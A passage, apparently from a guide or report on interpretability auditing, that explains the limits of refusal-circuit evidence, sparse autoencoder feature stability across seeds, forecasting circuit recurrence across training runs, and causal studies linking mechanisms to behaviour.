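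These checks can show that the circuit matters, but not that it is the only one. The model may have duplicates that take over when the circuit fails, or a separate mechanism for requests in another language. To support a claim that the model has no way to do something, researchers would have to account for everything outside the circuit, which nobody can yet do for a large model.

An auditor with only one autoencoder can partly predict which features would reappear in autoencoders trained from other seeds. Lim and colleagues did this using six simple measurements of a single autoencoder. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to those of its neighbours, and features with closer neighbours were more stable. This helps identify features that depend on the autoencoder's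 seed, but a stable feature may still play no part in refusals.

Before the next run, the auditor can only forecast whether the new model will have the circuit. The forecast must be based on several earlier runs of the recipe, each searched separately, and on a description of the circuit general enough to apply when it appears in different units or layers. By the same arithmetic as for rare faults, even if all of five runs contain the circuit, its true frequency could be as low as 55%, and it would take 59 runs in a row with the circuit to support a frequency of at least 95%. Once the new model exists, the auditor should search it directly and repeat the checks, since a forecast can't show that this particular model has the circuit.

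To support a claim about the training recipe, researchers need to show how often it produces the mechanism and why. They can measure how often by training with many seeds, but to find the cause they have to change the recipe. Biderman and colleagues describe examples of both. Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and related their attention patterns to their behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly, shortly before their grammar improves. They then changed when this representation formed and confirmed that it led to the improvement.

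An auditor could study refusals in the same way by changing the safety examples, retraining several models and checking whether the circuit and the behaviour change together. An auditor of a large model would usually have to do this on smaller ones, so they would also need to show that the relationship holds as models grow.
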